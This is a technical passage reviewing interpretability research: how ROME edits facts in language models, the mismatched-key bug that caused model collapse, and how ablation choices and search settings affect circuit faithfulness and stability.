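ROME changes the second weight matrix of a chosen MLP layer, which turns neuron activations into the layer's output. Meng and colleagues treat this matrix as a store of key-value pairs. A key is the whole pattern of neuron activations at a token, and its value is the output that the matrix produces from that pattern. To make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, ROME edits the 18th layer in three steps:

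1. It runs the model on the subject's name and records the neuron activations at the last subject token. These activations depend on the preceding text, so ROME puts 20 short random texts, called prefixes, in front of the name and averages the results. This average is the key.
2. It uses gradient descent to search for an MLP output at that token that makes the model answer "Rome". A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower. The output it finds is the new value.
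3. It changes the matrix so that the key produces the new value.

The third step needs no training, because it has an exact solution:

new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- W is the matrix before the edit.
- k is the key from step 1, and v is the value from step 2.
- Wk is the old output for that key, so v − Wk is the change the edit has to make.
- C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already in use. Meng and colleagues estimate it, up to a constant factor, from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.
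- C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.

The numerator is a column multiplied by a row, which gives a matrix of rank one (hence the name Rank-One Model Editing). The denominator is a single number.

To derive the formula, Meng and colleagues assume that W already maps the old keys K to their values V with the least squared error, so WC = VKᵀ. The new matrix Ŵ must also map k to v, which adds a term with an unknown vector Λ and gives ŴC = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Substituting this into Ŵk = v gives Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

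The formula also gives the edit's effect on any other token. If that token has key q, the layer's output changes by

(v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The fraction is 1 when q is the edited key. It should be close to 0 for most unrelated tokens, because C⁻¹ gives less weight to patterns that many keys share.

### Edits that broke the model

ROME performed well on average when Meng and colleagues tested it on 7,500 CounterFact records in GPT-2 XL. The new object became more probable than the old one on 100.0% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of the paraphrases. For similar subjects, whose facts should not have changed, the original object was more probable than the new one on 75.4% of prompts after editing, compared with 78.1% before.

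Problems appeared when researchers edited the same model many times in a row. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes "disabling edits", single edits after which a model can no longer do other tasks, recall facts edited earlier or accept new edits. In the paper's example, the model starts a sentence about how to get to a place called Bay and soon repeats only "Italy". The repeated word is usually the answer that the edit inserted.

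They used two measures to find such edits. The first was the size of the update, calculated as the norm of the matrix that ROME adds to W divided by the number of entries. The second was the entropy of the words in ten texts written by the edited model, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that repeats a single word scores 0, and one that uses many words about equally often scores close to 1.

On the questions in zsRE, every edit had a small update and high entropy. On CounterFact, the edits formed two clusters, one with much larger updates. Unlike zsRE, CounterFact inserts false facts, uses sentences to complete instead of questions, and mostly has one-word answers. Gupta and Anumanchipalli couldn't say which difference was responsible.

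They also studied ROME's objective and code but found no reason for the large updates. As a last resort, they rewrote the code from the published equation, and the disabling edits disappeared.

### Two keys in one formula

The cause was the key. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, traced the collapse to it, and they credit Gupta's group with finding the same discrepancy independently. The derivation uses one key throughout, but the code used two: the average over prefixes, k̄, and the key from the prompt without a prefix, k₀. The code therefore computed

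update = (v − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k̄)ᵀk₀)

With a single key, the denominator is kᵀC⁻¹k, a kind of squared length, so it is always positive and is small only if the key itself is small in this measure. With two keys, the denominator measures how much they overlap. It can be close to zero even when both keys are large, and dividing by it then produces a very large update.

In a two-neuron example, suppose C is the identity matrix and k̄ is (2, 0). For an ordinary subject, k₀ might be (1.9, 0.3), which is close to k̄ and gives a denominator of 3.8. For an unusual subject, k₀ might be (0.02, 1), which gives a denominator of 0.04. The table shows how far the edit moves the layer's output at the subject, as a multiple of v − Wk, where k is the key used in that version.

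| Subject | Version | Prompt without a prefix | Prompt with a prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Two keys | 1 | 1.05 |
| Ordinary | k̄ throughout | 0.95 | 1 |
| Unusual | Two keys | 1 | 100 |
| Unusual | k̄ throughout | 0.01 | 1 |

With two keys, the layer still produces exactly the intended output at the subject when the prompt has no prefix. But when the unusual subject appears later in a text, the change is 100 times as large as intended, and other tokens whose keys overlap with k̄ also receive a large change. All these changes point along v − Wk₀, which ROME computes to make the model produce the new answer. This probably explains why broken models repeat that answer.

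The measurements by Yang and colleagues fit this account. They compared the edits that cause collapse with 1,000 other CounterFact edits.

| Model | Denominator, other edits | Denominator, collapse cases | Numerator, other edits | Numerator, collapse cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 9.60 | 0.04 | 79.91 | 168.55 |
| GPT-J | 12.78 | 0.04 | 88.69 | 140.27 |
| Llama2-7b | 2.63 | 0.01 | 16.52 | 4.57 |

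In GPT-2 XL, the average norm of the numerator roughly doubled in the collapse cases, while the average absolute value of the denominator was 240 times smaller.

### Subjects at the start of the prompt

The mismatch was present in every edit, but it did serious harm only when the two keys were very different. In nearly all the collapse cases in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt. Such a subject is the first token of the input only when no prefix is added.

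First tokens have unusual activations in these models. Yang and colleagues found that, in the layer of GPT-2 XL that ROME edits, the average distance of keys from their centre was 0.578 for first tokens and 13.895 for later ones. First tokens therefore have nearly the same key whatever the word is, and this key is far from the keys that the same words have later in a text.

An experiment with newer models gives stronger evidence that the subject's position matters. The tokenisers of Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b add a special token at the start of every input, so the subject never comes first. These models did not collapse after the edits that broke GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but they did when Yang and colleagues removed the special token.

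The subject's position could also explain the difference between the datasets. Questions usually begin with a word such as "Who" or "What", so the subject in zsRE is rarely the first token. If this is the reason, the question format protected zsRE, not the truth of its facts or the length of its answers.

The reason first tokens are unusual is less clear. In a GPT-style model the first token can attend only to itself, and Yang and colleagues found no similar difference in the encoder of T5-3B, where every token can attend to every other. They also tried giving the first token the position embedding of the second. In GPT-2 XL, this lowered the average perplexity after the harmful edits from 19,878 to 1,398, which is still a collapse. The change also failed to prevent collapse in GPT-J, and in Llama2-7b without its special token, so position embeddings can be only part of the cause.

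Llama2-7b had 21 collapse cases of its own among the 21,919 CounterFact records, all with subjects that ended in a full stop. Yang and colleagues didn't investigate why. The same edits did not collapse the four other models they tested.

### Results with a single key

Yang and colleagues replaced k₀ with k̄ everywhere in the code and repeated the edits. The table gives the highest perplexity of any edited model on a fixed set of texts. The collapse counts for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are calculated from the percentages they reported.

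| Model | Collapse cases | Before editing | Original code | k̄ throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77 | 68.8 | 26,085 | 70.7 |
| GPT-J | 85 | 49.0 | 25,909 | 51.8 |
| Llama2-7b | 21 | 33.2 | 10,575 | 33.2 |

No edit caused a collapse after the correction. (Another set of results in the same paper has a maximum of 179,186 for GPT-2 XL with the original code. The lowest value in that set is 2,178, so even the mildest of these edits ruined the model.)

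The correction hardly affected ordinary edits. Gupta and Anumanchipalli compared their rewritten version, r-ROME, with the original on 5,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL.

| Score | Original code | r-ROME |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | 99.92 | 99.78 |
| Paraphrases | 96.29 | 97.40 |
| Similar subjects left unchanged | 75.80 | 74.86 |
| Combined score | 89.32 | 89.16 |

The problem could go unnoticed in these averages because even if all 77 collapse cases had scored zero on every test, they would have lowered an average over the whole dataset by only about 0.35 percentage points. Making edits one after another is a much harsher test, since one disabling edit spoils everything that follows. With the original code, GPT-J suddenly lost its ability to do standard language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. With r-ROME, the updates were orders of magnitude smaller and the sudden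 loss didn't occur.

Using k̄ throughout stops the collapse, but the edit still fails on prompts that start with the subject. As the last row of the two-neuron example shows, the small overlap between the keys is no longer in the denominator, but it now limits how much of the change reaches the prompt without a prefix. Yang and colleagues found this failure in all three models and largely removed it by putting one of the editing prefixes in front of the test prompts.

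| Model | Facts | Prefix at test | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Collapse cases | No | 5.19% | 14.29% | 97.40% |
| GPT-2 XL | Collapse cases | Yes | 100% | 16.88% | 100% |
| GPT-2 XL | All others | No | 96.16% | 41.88% | 97.34% |
| GPT-J | Collapse cases | No | 30.59% | 30.77% | 82.35% |
| GPT-J | Collapse cases | Yes | 100% | 32.94% | 89.41% |
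| GPT-J | All others | No | 99.77% | 50.00% | 95.61% |
| Llama2-7b | Collapse cases | No | 18.65% | 12.70% | 100% |
| Llama2-7b | Collapse cases | Yes | 91.27% | 29.37% | 100% |
| Llama2-7b | All others | No | 91.95% | 46.73% | 97.56% |

(The two groups scored their edits differently, so the paraphrase scores here can't be compared with those for r-ROME.)

Adding a prefix at test time only works around the mismatch, because users of the edited model may well begin a prompt with the subject. Using k₀ throughout would also avoid the mismatch, but for these subjects k₀ is nearly the same as the key of any other first token, so the edit would probably affect the start of unrelated prompts. Meng and colleagues had tried computing the key without prefixes, and the combined score fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

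### What looked like fragile facts

The disabling edits were partly an artefact of ROME's code, since the same facts can be edited harmlessly with a single key. Before the discrepancy was discovered, these edits seemed to show that ROME couldn't change certain facts without breaking the model. The unusual first-token activations, however, are a real property of the models, and the facts whose edits caused collapse still do worse than other facts on paraphrases, even with a prefix.

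The discrepancy could also have made some layers look fragile. In GPT-2 XL, the keys of first tokens are about as spread out as those of later tokens until about layer 8, then quickly become more similar to one another. If this is what makes the two keys diverge, the original code should be safe in the early layers and dangerous in the middle ones. A researcher comparing the damage from edits at different layers might then wrongly conclude that the middle layers hold something vital, when the difference came from the denominator in the update formula.

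The correction doesn't affect the case that facts are stored in the middle MLP layers, because both versions of ROME edit the same matrix and succeed about equally often. It also can't explain why causal tracing failed to predict edit success in the 2023 experiments of Hase and colleagues. They probably used the original code, but only two or three of their 652 facts in GPT-J would have been affected if collapse cases were as common among them as in the full dataset.

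### Which version later studies used

A study that reports results for "ROME" may have used either version. In spring 2024, Akshat asked the maintainers of EasyEdit, a toolkit of editing methods, to adopt r-ROME (*Incorporating Corrected Implementation of ROME in EasyEdit*). They agreed, and Gupta's group submitted the code, but the maintainers put off adding it until after a conference deadline in May.

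In November 2024, ZJUNLP's *KnowEdit* (2024), the project page for a survey and benchmark that use EasyEdit, announced improved results after the team fixed "computational bugs" in ROME and MEMIT, but it doesn't specify whether the mismatched keys were among them. *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, the front page of the original code by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), doesn't mention a correction.

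Some later work, such as *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, 2025), lists ROME and R-ROME as different methods. That paper, which experiments on LLaMA2, Qwen and Mistral models, adds a module that separates the keys used for editing from the model's own activations. It reports that the module raises success on robustness tests by up to 66.4%. If a paper doesn't name the version it used, readers have to find the line in its code that computes the denominator and check whether both keys come from the same prompts.

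## Circuits: the effect of the ablation rule, the averaging rule and the prompt sample

Most of the localisation claims so far have concerned a layer or a few neurons. Claims about circuits are broader, because a circuit includes all the components and connections on the route from input to output. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure its faithfulness, which is how closely the remaining model reproduces the full model's behaviour. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that the same circuit can get very different faithfulness scores depending on the ablation method.

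Most circuit research is about copying or grammar, partly because a program can generate as many prompts for these tasks as researchers need. In this section, only the experiments on athletes' sports and on science exam questions test what a model knows.

### Six choices in every test

Each component receives the output of every earlier component through the residual stream, and researchers call each of these connections an edge. Ablating a whole component changes what all later components receive from it, while ablating one edge changes this for only one later component. Whether to ablate components or edges is one of six choices that Miller and colleagues use to describe an ablation test.

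| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, attention heads and MLP layers, or single neurons |
| Component type | A component's whole output, one edge, or one complete path from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, a mean over many prompts, or the value from another prompt (resample ablation) |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those that the circuit does not include |
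| Direction | Damage a clean run, or restore clean activations in a corrupted run |
| Set | Intervene on the circuit, or on everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

The last two choices combine into four tests. In a clean run, ablating the circuit should destroy the answer, and ablating everything else should leave it intact. In a corrupted run, restoring the circuit should bring the answer back, and restoring everything else should not.

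Two of these tests differ in which edges can carry information about the clean prompt, though they look equivalent. If a researcher ablates all the edges outside the circuit in a clean run, only the circuit's edges can carry that information. If the researcher instead restores the circuit's components in a corrupted run, each one sends its clean output to every later component, including along edges outside the circuit. The second test can therefore credit a circuit with the effects of connections it does not contain.

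### A circuit for athletes' sports

For their factual case, Miller and colleagues used a circuit that earlier researchers had described in Pythia-2.8B. The prompt gives one example, that Tiger Woods plays golf, and the model then has to name the sport of another athlete, such as Phil Simms. The athletes in question all play football, basketball or baseball, and the answer counts as correct if the right sport scores highest of the three.

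Miller and colleagues ablated all the edges outside the circuit, using either mean activations or activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, such as Babe Ruth. The circuit's share of correct answers was 0% with the second method, much lower than with mean activations.

The two ablation methods give different baseline accuracies. When Miller and colleagues ablated the whole model with mean activations, the model got about 33% right, as expected from guessing among three sports. When they used activations from another athlete's prompt, it got 0% right, because these activations always favour a wrong sport.

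Suppose the circuit adds 2 to the logit difference between "football" and "baseball". If the rest of the model contributes nothing, the difference is 2 and the model answers correctly. If the rest of the model contributes −3 because its activations come from the Babe Ruth prompt, the difference is −1 and the model answers incorrectly. Accuracy could therefore fall from 100% to 0% even though the circuit contributes the same amount both times. Also reporting the logit difference would show that the circuit had moved it from −3 to −1.

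The 0% score doesn't refute the original study. As Miller and colleagues point out, the study aimed to find where the model recalls an athlete's sport, not to find every component needed to produce the answer. A correct account of the recall step could fail a test of the complete circuit.

### The indirect-object circuit

Miller and colleagues examined a second circuit in more detail, the published GPT-2 small circuit for indirect object identification. In this task, the model must complete a sentence about John and Mary by copying the right name from the prompt, so the task doesn't test stored facts.

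The original researchers ablated the components outside the circuit and measured how much of the logit difference between the two names remained:

recovery = 100 × (circuit's logit difference / full model's logit difference)

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested a circuit in GPT-2 small that identifies the indirect object of a sentence. It replaced the output of each component outside the circuit with that component's mean output over prompts containing three unrelated names, and it counted a component as part of the circuit only at particular token positions. The circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference between the correct and incorrect names.

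Miller and colleagues kept the circuit the same and changed the test:

- Ablating edges instead of whole components gave substantially higher scores.
- Using values from another prompt instead of means gave lower scores, although the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole components.
- Ignoring the circuit's token positions, and ablating everything outside it at every position, also lowered the scores.
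- Using more prompts to calculate the means raised the scores.

Some combinations gave scores above 100%, which means that the ablated parts had, on balance, been reducing the model's preference for the right name. Others gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit prefers the wrong name.

The median was well above 100% when they ablated edges at specific token positions. The original researchers defined their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, so this test matches their claim more closely than the one that gave 87%. If the original researchers had used it, they might have looked for the missing parts that reduce the logit difference.

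Within the task, the circuit recovered more when the giver's name came first ("John and Mary … John") than when it came second ("Mary and John … John"). A single score for the task therefore depends on the mix of sentence templates.

Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in a circuit for completing Python documentation. When they ablated everything outside its published token positions, the scores were low, which suggests that the model does important computation for this task at other positions.

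### Averaging before or after dividing

Even after a researcher has settled the ablation, there are two ways to average the recovery over prompts. Suppose there are two prompts.

| | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |

The original study of the indirect-object circuit averaged the logit differences across prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. For these two prompts, that gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating the recovery for each prompt and then averaging gives 137.5%. The first method is equivalent to an average of the two recoveries weighted by the full model's logit difference, so prompt 1 counts eight times as much as prompt 2.

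On the real prompts, Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores when they averaged last. Some individual recoveries were in the tens of thousands of percent. For example, a full-model difference of 0.01 and a circuit difference of 2 give a recovery of 20,000%.

Averaging last can also lower the score. If the full model slightly preferred the wrong name on prompt 2, with a logit difference of −0.5, the recovery on that prompt would be −200%, even though the circuit chose the right name. The overall score would then be 114% with averaging first and −62.5% with averaging last.

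Averaging first is safer when some of the full model's logit differences are close to zero, but it can hide errors. In the table, the circuit falls short by 1 on the first prompt and overshoots by 0.5 on the second, so the errors partly cancel. Recovery is not close to 89% on either prompt, even though the 89% looks like a good match. For the indirect-object circuit, the middle half of the individual recoveries spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend examining the worst cases as well as the average.

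### Why the correct circuit depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues tested whether these problems disappear when researchers know exactly how a model works. They used tiny transformers whose weights a compiler had generated directly from a short program, so the algorithm was already known.

One of these models calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. An attention head in the second layer has a direct edge from the input, and the model uses this edge only to get the position of each character.

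Resample ablation replaces the edge's value with its value from another input of the same length. Both inputs have the same positions, so the output doesn't change, and by this test the edge isn't part of the circuit. Zero ablation removes the position information, so the calculation fails and the edge counts as part of the circuit. A mean taken separately at each position would also preserve the position information, so it would give the same result as resample ablation.

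The ablation rule affects how researchers judge automated search methods. Conmy and colleagues tested three methods on compiled models, counting the circuits required under zero ablation as correct. But the methods themselves used or approximated resample ablation, and none fully recovered those circuits. Miller and colleagues instead counted the circuits required under resample ablation as correct, and adapted all three methods to work with edges. All three then recovered the circuits perfectly.

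The replacement value also has a large effect on circuit size in GPT-2. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran Conmy and colleagues' search algorithm repeatedly on the indirect-object task with the same threshold. The circuits averaged 353 edges when the replacement values came from another prompt and 2,195 when they were zeros. Zeros are expected to give larger circuits because they remove more information.

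The algorithm tests edges one at a time, and Chen and colleagues varied the order in which it went through the heads in each layer. This order should not affect how the model works. But even when the ablation used values from another prompt, only 174 of the 608 edges selected in at least one run were selected in every run.

### Preferred defaults or a precise question

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task a circuit has to perform. In the indirect-object task, the model has to predict that a name comes next and then choose between Mary and John. Replacing activations with their means over similar sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose the name, whereas replacing them with zeros removes that information and the circuit has to do both. Miller and colleagues want researchers to decide which task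 they mean and to describe the ablation precisely.

Zhang and Nanda instead recommend token replacement as the default corruption and logit difference as the default score, which makes studies easier to compare. This advice is compatible with the earlier recommendation if researchers treat the defaults as suited to a particular question. For example, replacing one athlete's name with another suits a claim about how a model chooses football over baseball, but not a claim about why it names a sport at all.

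Some choices also depend on the claim being tested. Miller and colleagues advise testing a circuit at the level of edges if it consists of edges, and at particular token positions if it specifies them. Zhang and Nanda don't consider their defaults sufficient for finding a complete circuit. Patching one head at a time missed important heads in the indirect-object task, and they conclude that finding the rest requires manual inspection and more precise patching of individual paths.

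### Changing the prompts and the search settings

Miller and colleagues mostly tested circuits that other researchers had already found. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested how much the circuit itself changes when researchers repeat the search. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement and completing a range of years, so none of the results concern recall of facts.

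Their main search method uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect, combines the estimates over all prompts, and keeps a small set of high-scoring edges. The per-prompt estimates are already noisy before the method combines them. When they measured exact effects on individual prompts in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean. With a simpler gradient-based estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

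They then changed the prompts in three ways. For the bootstrap, they built 100 datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, so that some appeared several times and others not at all. They also generated new datasets and paraphrased the prompts. They compared the resulting circuits using two measures:

overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in either circuit

error = share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's

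For example, two circuits of 20 edges that share 14 edges have an overlap of 14/26, or 0.54. The first two columns of results below are the published averages. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, so the last two columns are averages calculated from their detailed results for the five combinations of model and task that all three experiments cover.

| Change to the prompts | Overlap, all results | Error, all results | Overlap, same five combinations | Error, same five combinations |
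|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Circuits from paraphrased prompts and circuits from new datasets have almost the same error when compared on the same five combinations. In the published averages, the circuits from paraphrased prompts seem to have half the error. That gap came mainly from the agreement task, where the circuits in the Llama models had errors of 0.74 or more.

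The low overlap under the bootstrap remains, but it is hard to interpret. A bootstrap is meant to imitate the variation between new samples, so bootstrapped and new datasets of the same size should give similar results. Yet the error for Llama-3.2-1B on the indirect-object task was 0.66 with the bootstrap and 0.15 with new datasets. The two experiments probably differed in something besides the sampling, such as the size of the datasets or the circuits.

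Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight combinations of model and task, only the agreement circuit in GPT-2 small met this standard. It had an overlap of 1.00 and, in their comparison of settings, usually consisted of a single edge. A standard based on overlap alone therefore favours very small circuits.

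Changing the search settings had an even larger effect. For the task with years, one group of settings produced a circuit of 28 edges for the instruction-tuned Llama model, and another produced a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Their errors were nearly the same, at 0.19 and 0.20.

This could mean that the model has several good circuits for the task, or that circuits this small hardly affect the output, whichever edges they contain. Five of the seven circuits in this comparison, with between 10 and 23 edges, had the same error and the same KL divergence to two significant figures. Scoring an empty circuit in the same way would test the second explanation. On the indirect-object task, the circuits in this model gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so their low overlap is weak evidence about whether the task has several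 valid circuits.

The same comparison also shows the problem Miller and colleagues described. Two groups of settings selected the same six edges for the indirect-object task, but the error was 0.69 with one and 0.82 with the other. The difference must therefore come from the test, probably from the replacement values.

The variation between circuits is also limited. Méloux and colleagues combined many settings to produce 330 circuits for the task with years in GPT-2 small. The selected edges differed between circuits, but only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges (1.4%) appeared in any of them, and one edge appeared in 91.5% of the circuits.

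Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability. Instability means the circuit changes when the data or settings change, and better estimates might reduce it. Non-identifiability means even unlimited data would not be enough to identify one circuit, because several fit equally well. Their experiments measure instability, which can occur with or without non-identifiability.

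### Different circuits, similar performance

Researchers can find out whether a difference in structure matters by testing each circuit on the prompts that produced the others. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues did this with a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). The model reads five random words, a target word and ten more words, then the first five again, and has to produce the target. The task requires no knowledge of what the words mean.

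The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the models' training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They generated three datasets for each condition. For each dataset, they used the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues to extract a circuit from each of five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, producing 75 circuits in total.

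Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, with averages of 0.385 and 0.366 in the largest model. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words also had more edges. Someone who compared only the circuits' structures might conclude that the models use different mechanisms for rare and common words.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the edges found for only one band perform a computation specific to that band. They added these edges to the ones that appeared in all five conditions. If the added edges were specific to their band, they should help much less on the others. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band.

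In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The edges found in all five recovered far less, only 14% in the largest model. The important edges were therefore widely shared across conditions, but a search could miss any one of them in some conditions.

Individual circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits extracted with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but those extracted with more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, since the larger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. This explanation fits the other results, but it means that a circuit can lack edges needed for some prompts even if the model uses the same mechanism for all of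 them.

### Keeping connections the circuit does not contain

Bayat Makou and colleagues also compared two ways of scoring a circuit. The stricter one keeps only the edges that the search selected. The more lenient one keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge.

Accuracy on the edges shared by all five conditions ranged from 12% to 62% under the strict test and from 51% to 99% under the lenient one. The difference between the two tests was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

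The 85-point difference is not typical of the error in published scores, because the shared edges were an incomplete circuit and left plenty of room for the extra connections to help. In the same model, complete circuits had an accuracy of about 88% under the strict test, so they could gain at most 12 points. The comparison does show that the lenient test can make a clearly inadequate circuit look almost perfect.

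### Could the tests detect two mechanisms?

A test that finds no difference between mechanisms is informative only if it can detect a difference when one exists. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a positive control, a task that requires two different computations. Each prompt began with one of two cue tokens. After one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. After the other, it had to ignore the earlier text and answer from a fixed list of token pairs memorised during training.

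They trained ten small transformers, and seven learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, they checked by direct ablation that the models used different components for each rule. In six models, removing the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLP layers after the first did the reverse. They ran the circuit search only on these six.

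| Comparison | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between circuits | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Circuit accuracy on the other prompts | About 100% | 57.7% |

The extra edges found for one rule didn't help with the other. The method can therefore detect a large difference between mechanisms, which makes its negative result for word frequency more convincing. It might still miss subtler differences in pretrained models. For example, it keeps or removes an edge at every token position at once, so it can't distinguish two mechanisms that use the same edge at different positions.

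In these small models, the MLP layers were needed to recall memorised token pairs, a simple form of stored fact, but not to copy from the prompt. However, Bayat Makou and colleagues designed the task to separate recall from copying, so this isn't evidence about where a pretrained model stores real-world facts.

They repeated the main experiment with a grammatical task in which the models had to choose between "is" and "are". The circuits again differed in structure, and the edges found for only one band again helped nearly as much on the others. The result that rarer words need larger circuits did not recur. In one model, Pythia-410M, the circuits had a statistically significant advantage of 1.9 percentage points on the band they came from.

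These experiments support two explanations for the different circuits: the search is unstable, and several small sets of edges can do the same job. They don't establish that the full model contains several independent mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that showing this would require removing several circuits from the model in a targeted way.

### How different can two working circuits be?

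Chen and colleagues argue that a model can have several working circuits with almost nothing in common. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit that performs the indirect-object task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges. The first circuit had 1,158 edges and the second had 1,289. Each chose the right name on 100% of prompts with the rest of the model set to zero, but the two circuits shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues got similar results for several grammatical tasks and for Python documentation.

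However, the circuits may not be independent. They shared 96 edges despite the penalty, about twice the 46 or so that two random sets of these sizes would share. Removing the first circuit from the full model leaves the second circuit's other 1,193 edges in place. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, the model should still do fairly well, but accuracy fell to 46.2%. The second circuit seems to depend on the few shared edges, or to work only when the rest of the model is ablated.

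In 20 searches with the penalty, Chen and colleagues found only 11 edges that appeared in every circuit. A circuit of just these 11 edges had an accuracy of over 90%, and three of them alone reached 86.7%. Those three edges run from the input to the first MLP layer, from that layer to head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output.

Head 10.7 is one of the two "negative name movers" that normally make the right name less likely, so its presence in a circuit that gets the right answer is surprising. The zero ablation may explain this. The head's only remaining input determines what it copies, not where it attends, so it should spread its attention evenly over the prompt. If it still makes the names it attends to less likely, it will lower the probability of "John", which appears twice, more than that of "Mary", which appears once. The three edges could then produce the right answer through a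 kind of counting that the full model doesn't rely on.

When Chen and colleagues excluded the three edges from the search, they found no circuit that was more than 80% accurate on the whole task. But when they treated the two name orders as separate tasks, they found accurate circuits for each order without these edges. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that standard searches return one circuit for a whole dataset without checking whether the model processes all the examples in the same way. Edges that seem essential to a task may be essential only because the researcher combined several kinds of prompt.

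*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* used a stricter search for alternatives, removing a circuit that distinguishes living from non-living things and running the search again on the remaining edges. In GPT-2, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, the new circuits had a faithfulness of less than 0.001, compared with at least 0.85 for the originals. A larger or more spread-out alternative could still exist. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' results because their alternatives could share edges with the first circuit, and the shared edges seem to matter most.

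### Heads and layers compared with neurons

The granularity of a circuit can change the finding as much as the ablation can. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Their six tasks included two sets of science exam questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge), addition, logic and copying information from the prompt. For each task, they built one circuit from attention heads and MLP layers, and another from individual MLP neurons.

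They first found a circuit for each prompt by taking the 10% of units with the highest estimated effects. The task's circuit then contained every unit that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

| Unit | Typical share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Specific to the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | Hardly |
| Neurons | 3.9% | Yes |

For circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing the circuits of other tasks. Removing a neuron circuit damaged its own task much more than other tasks, but few of the neurons recurred from one prompt to the next. These conclusions also held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with means instead of zeros.

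For the science questions, removing the circuit of heads and MLP layers clearly did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and composition. Comparing the circuit with those for addition or copying would show that much of it consists of MLP layers that many tasks need. A researcher who used only the random set as a control might instead conclude that the circuit contains the model's scientific knowledge.

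The search method affected the circuit more than the task did. Two methods that estimate component effects differently produced circuits for the same task with an average overlap of 0.23. When Li and Subramani used one of these methods on two different tasks, the average overlap was 0.56.

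## How to check that a localisation claim is robust

Researchers can check a localisation claim before publishing it, and most of the checks take little effort. The order of the checks matters because researchers who have already seen the results can't choose the score or the prompts independently of them.

### Write down the claim

The claim "the model stores landmarks' cities in its middle layers" is too vague to test until it specifies each item in this table.

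| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Fact or type of fact | The city of a landmark |
| Kind of claim | Causal: changing the site changes the answer |
| Units | MLP outputs, one per layer, at the last subject token |
| Size budget | At most two layers |
| Prompts | Landmarks that the model places correctly, in two English wordings |
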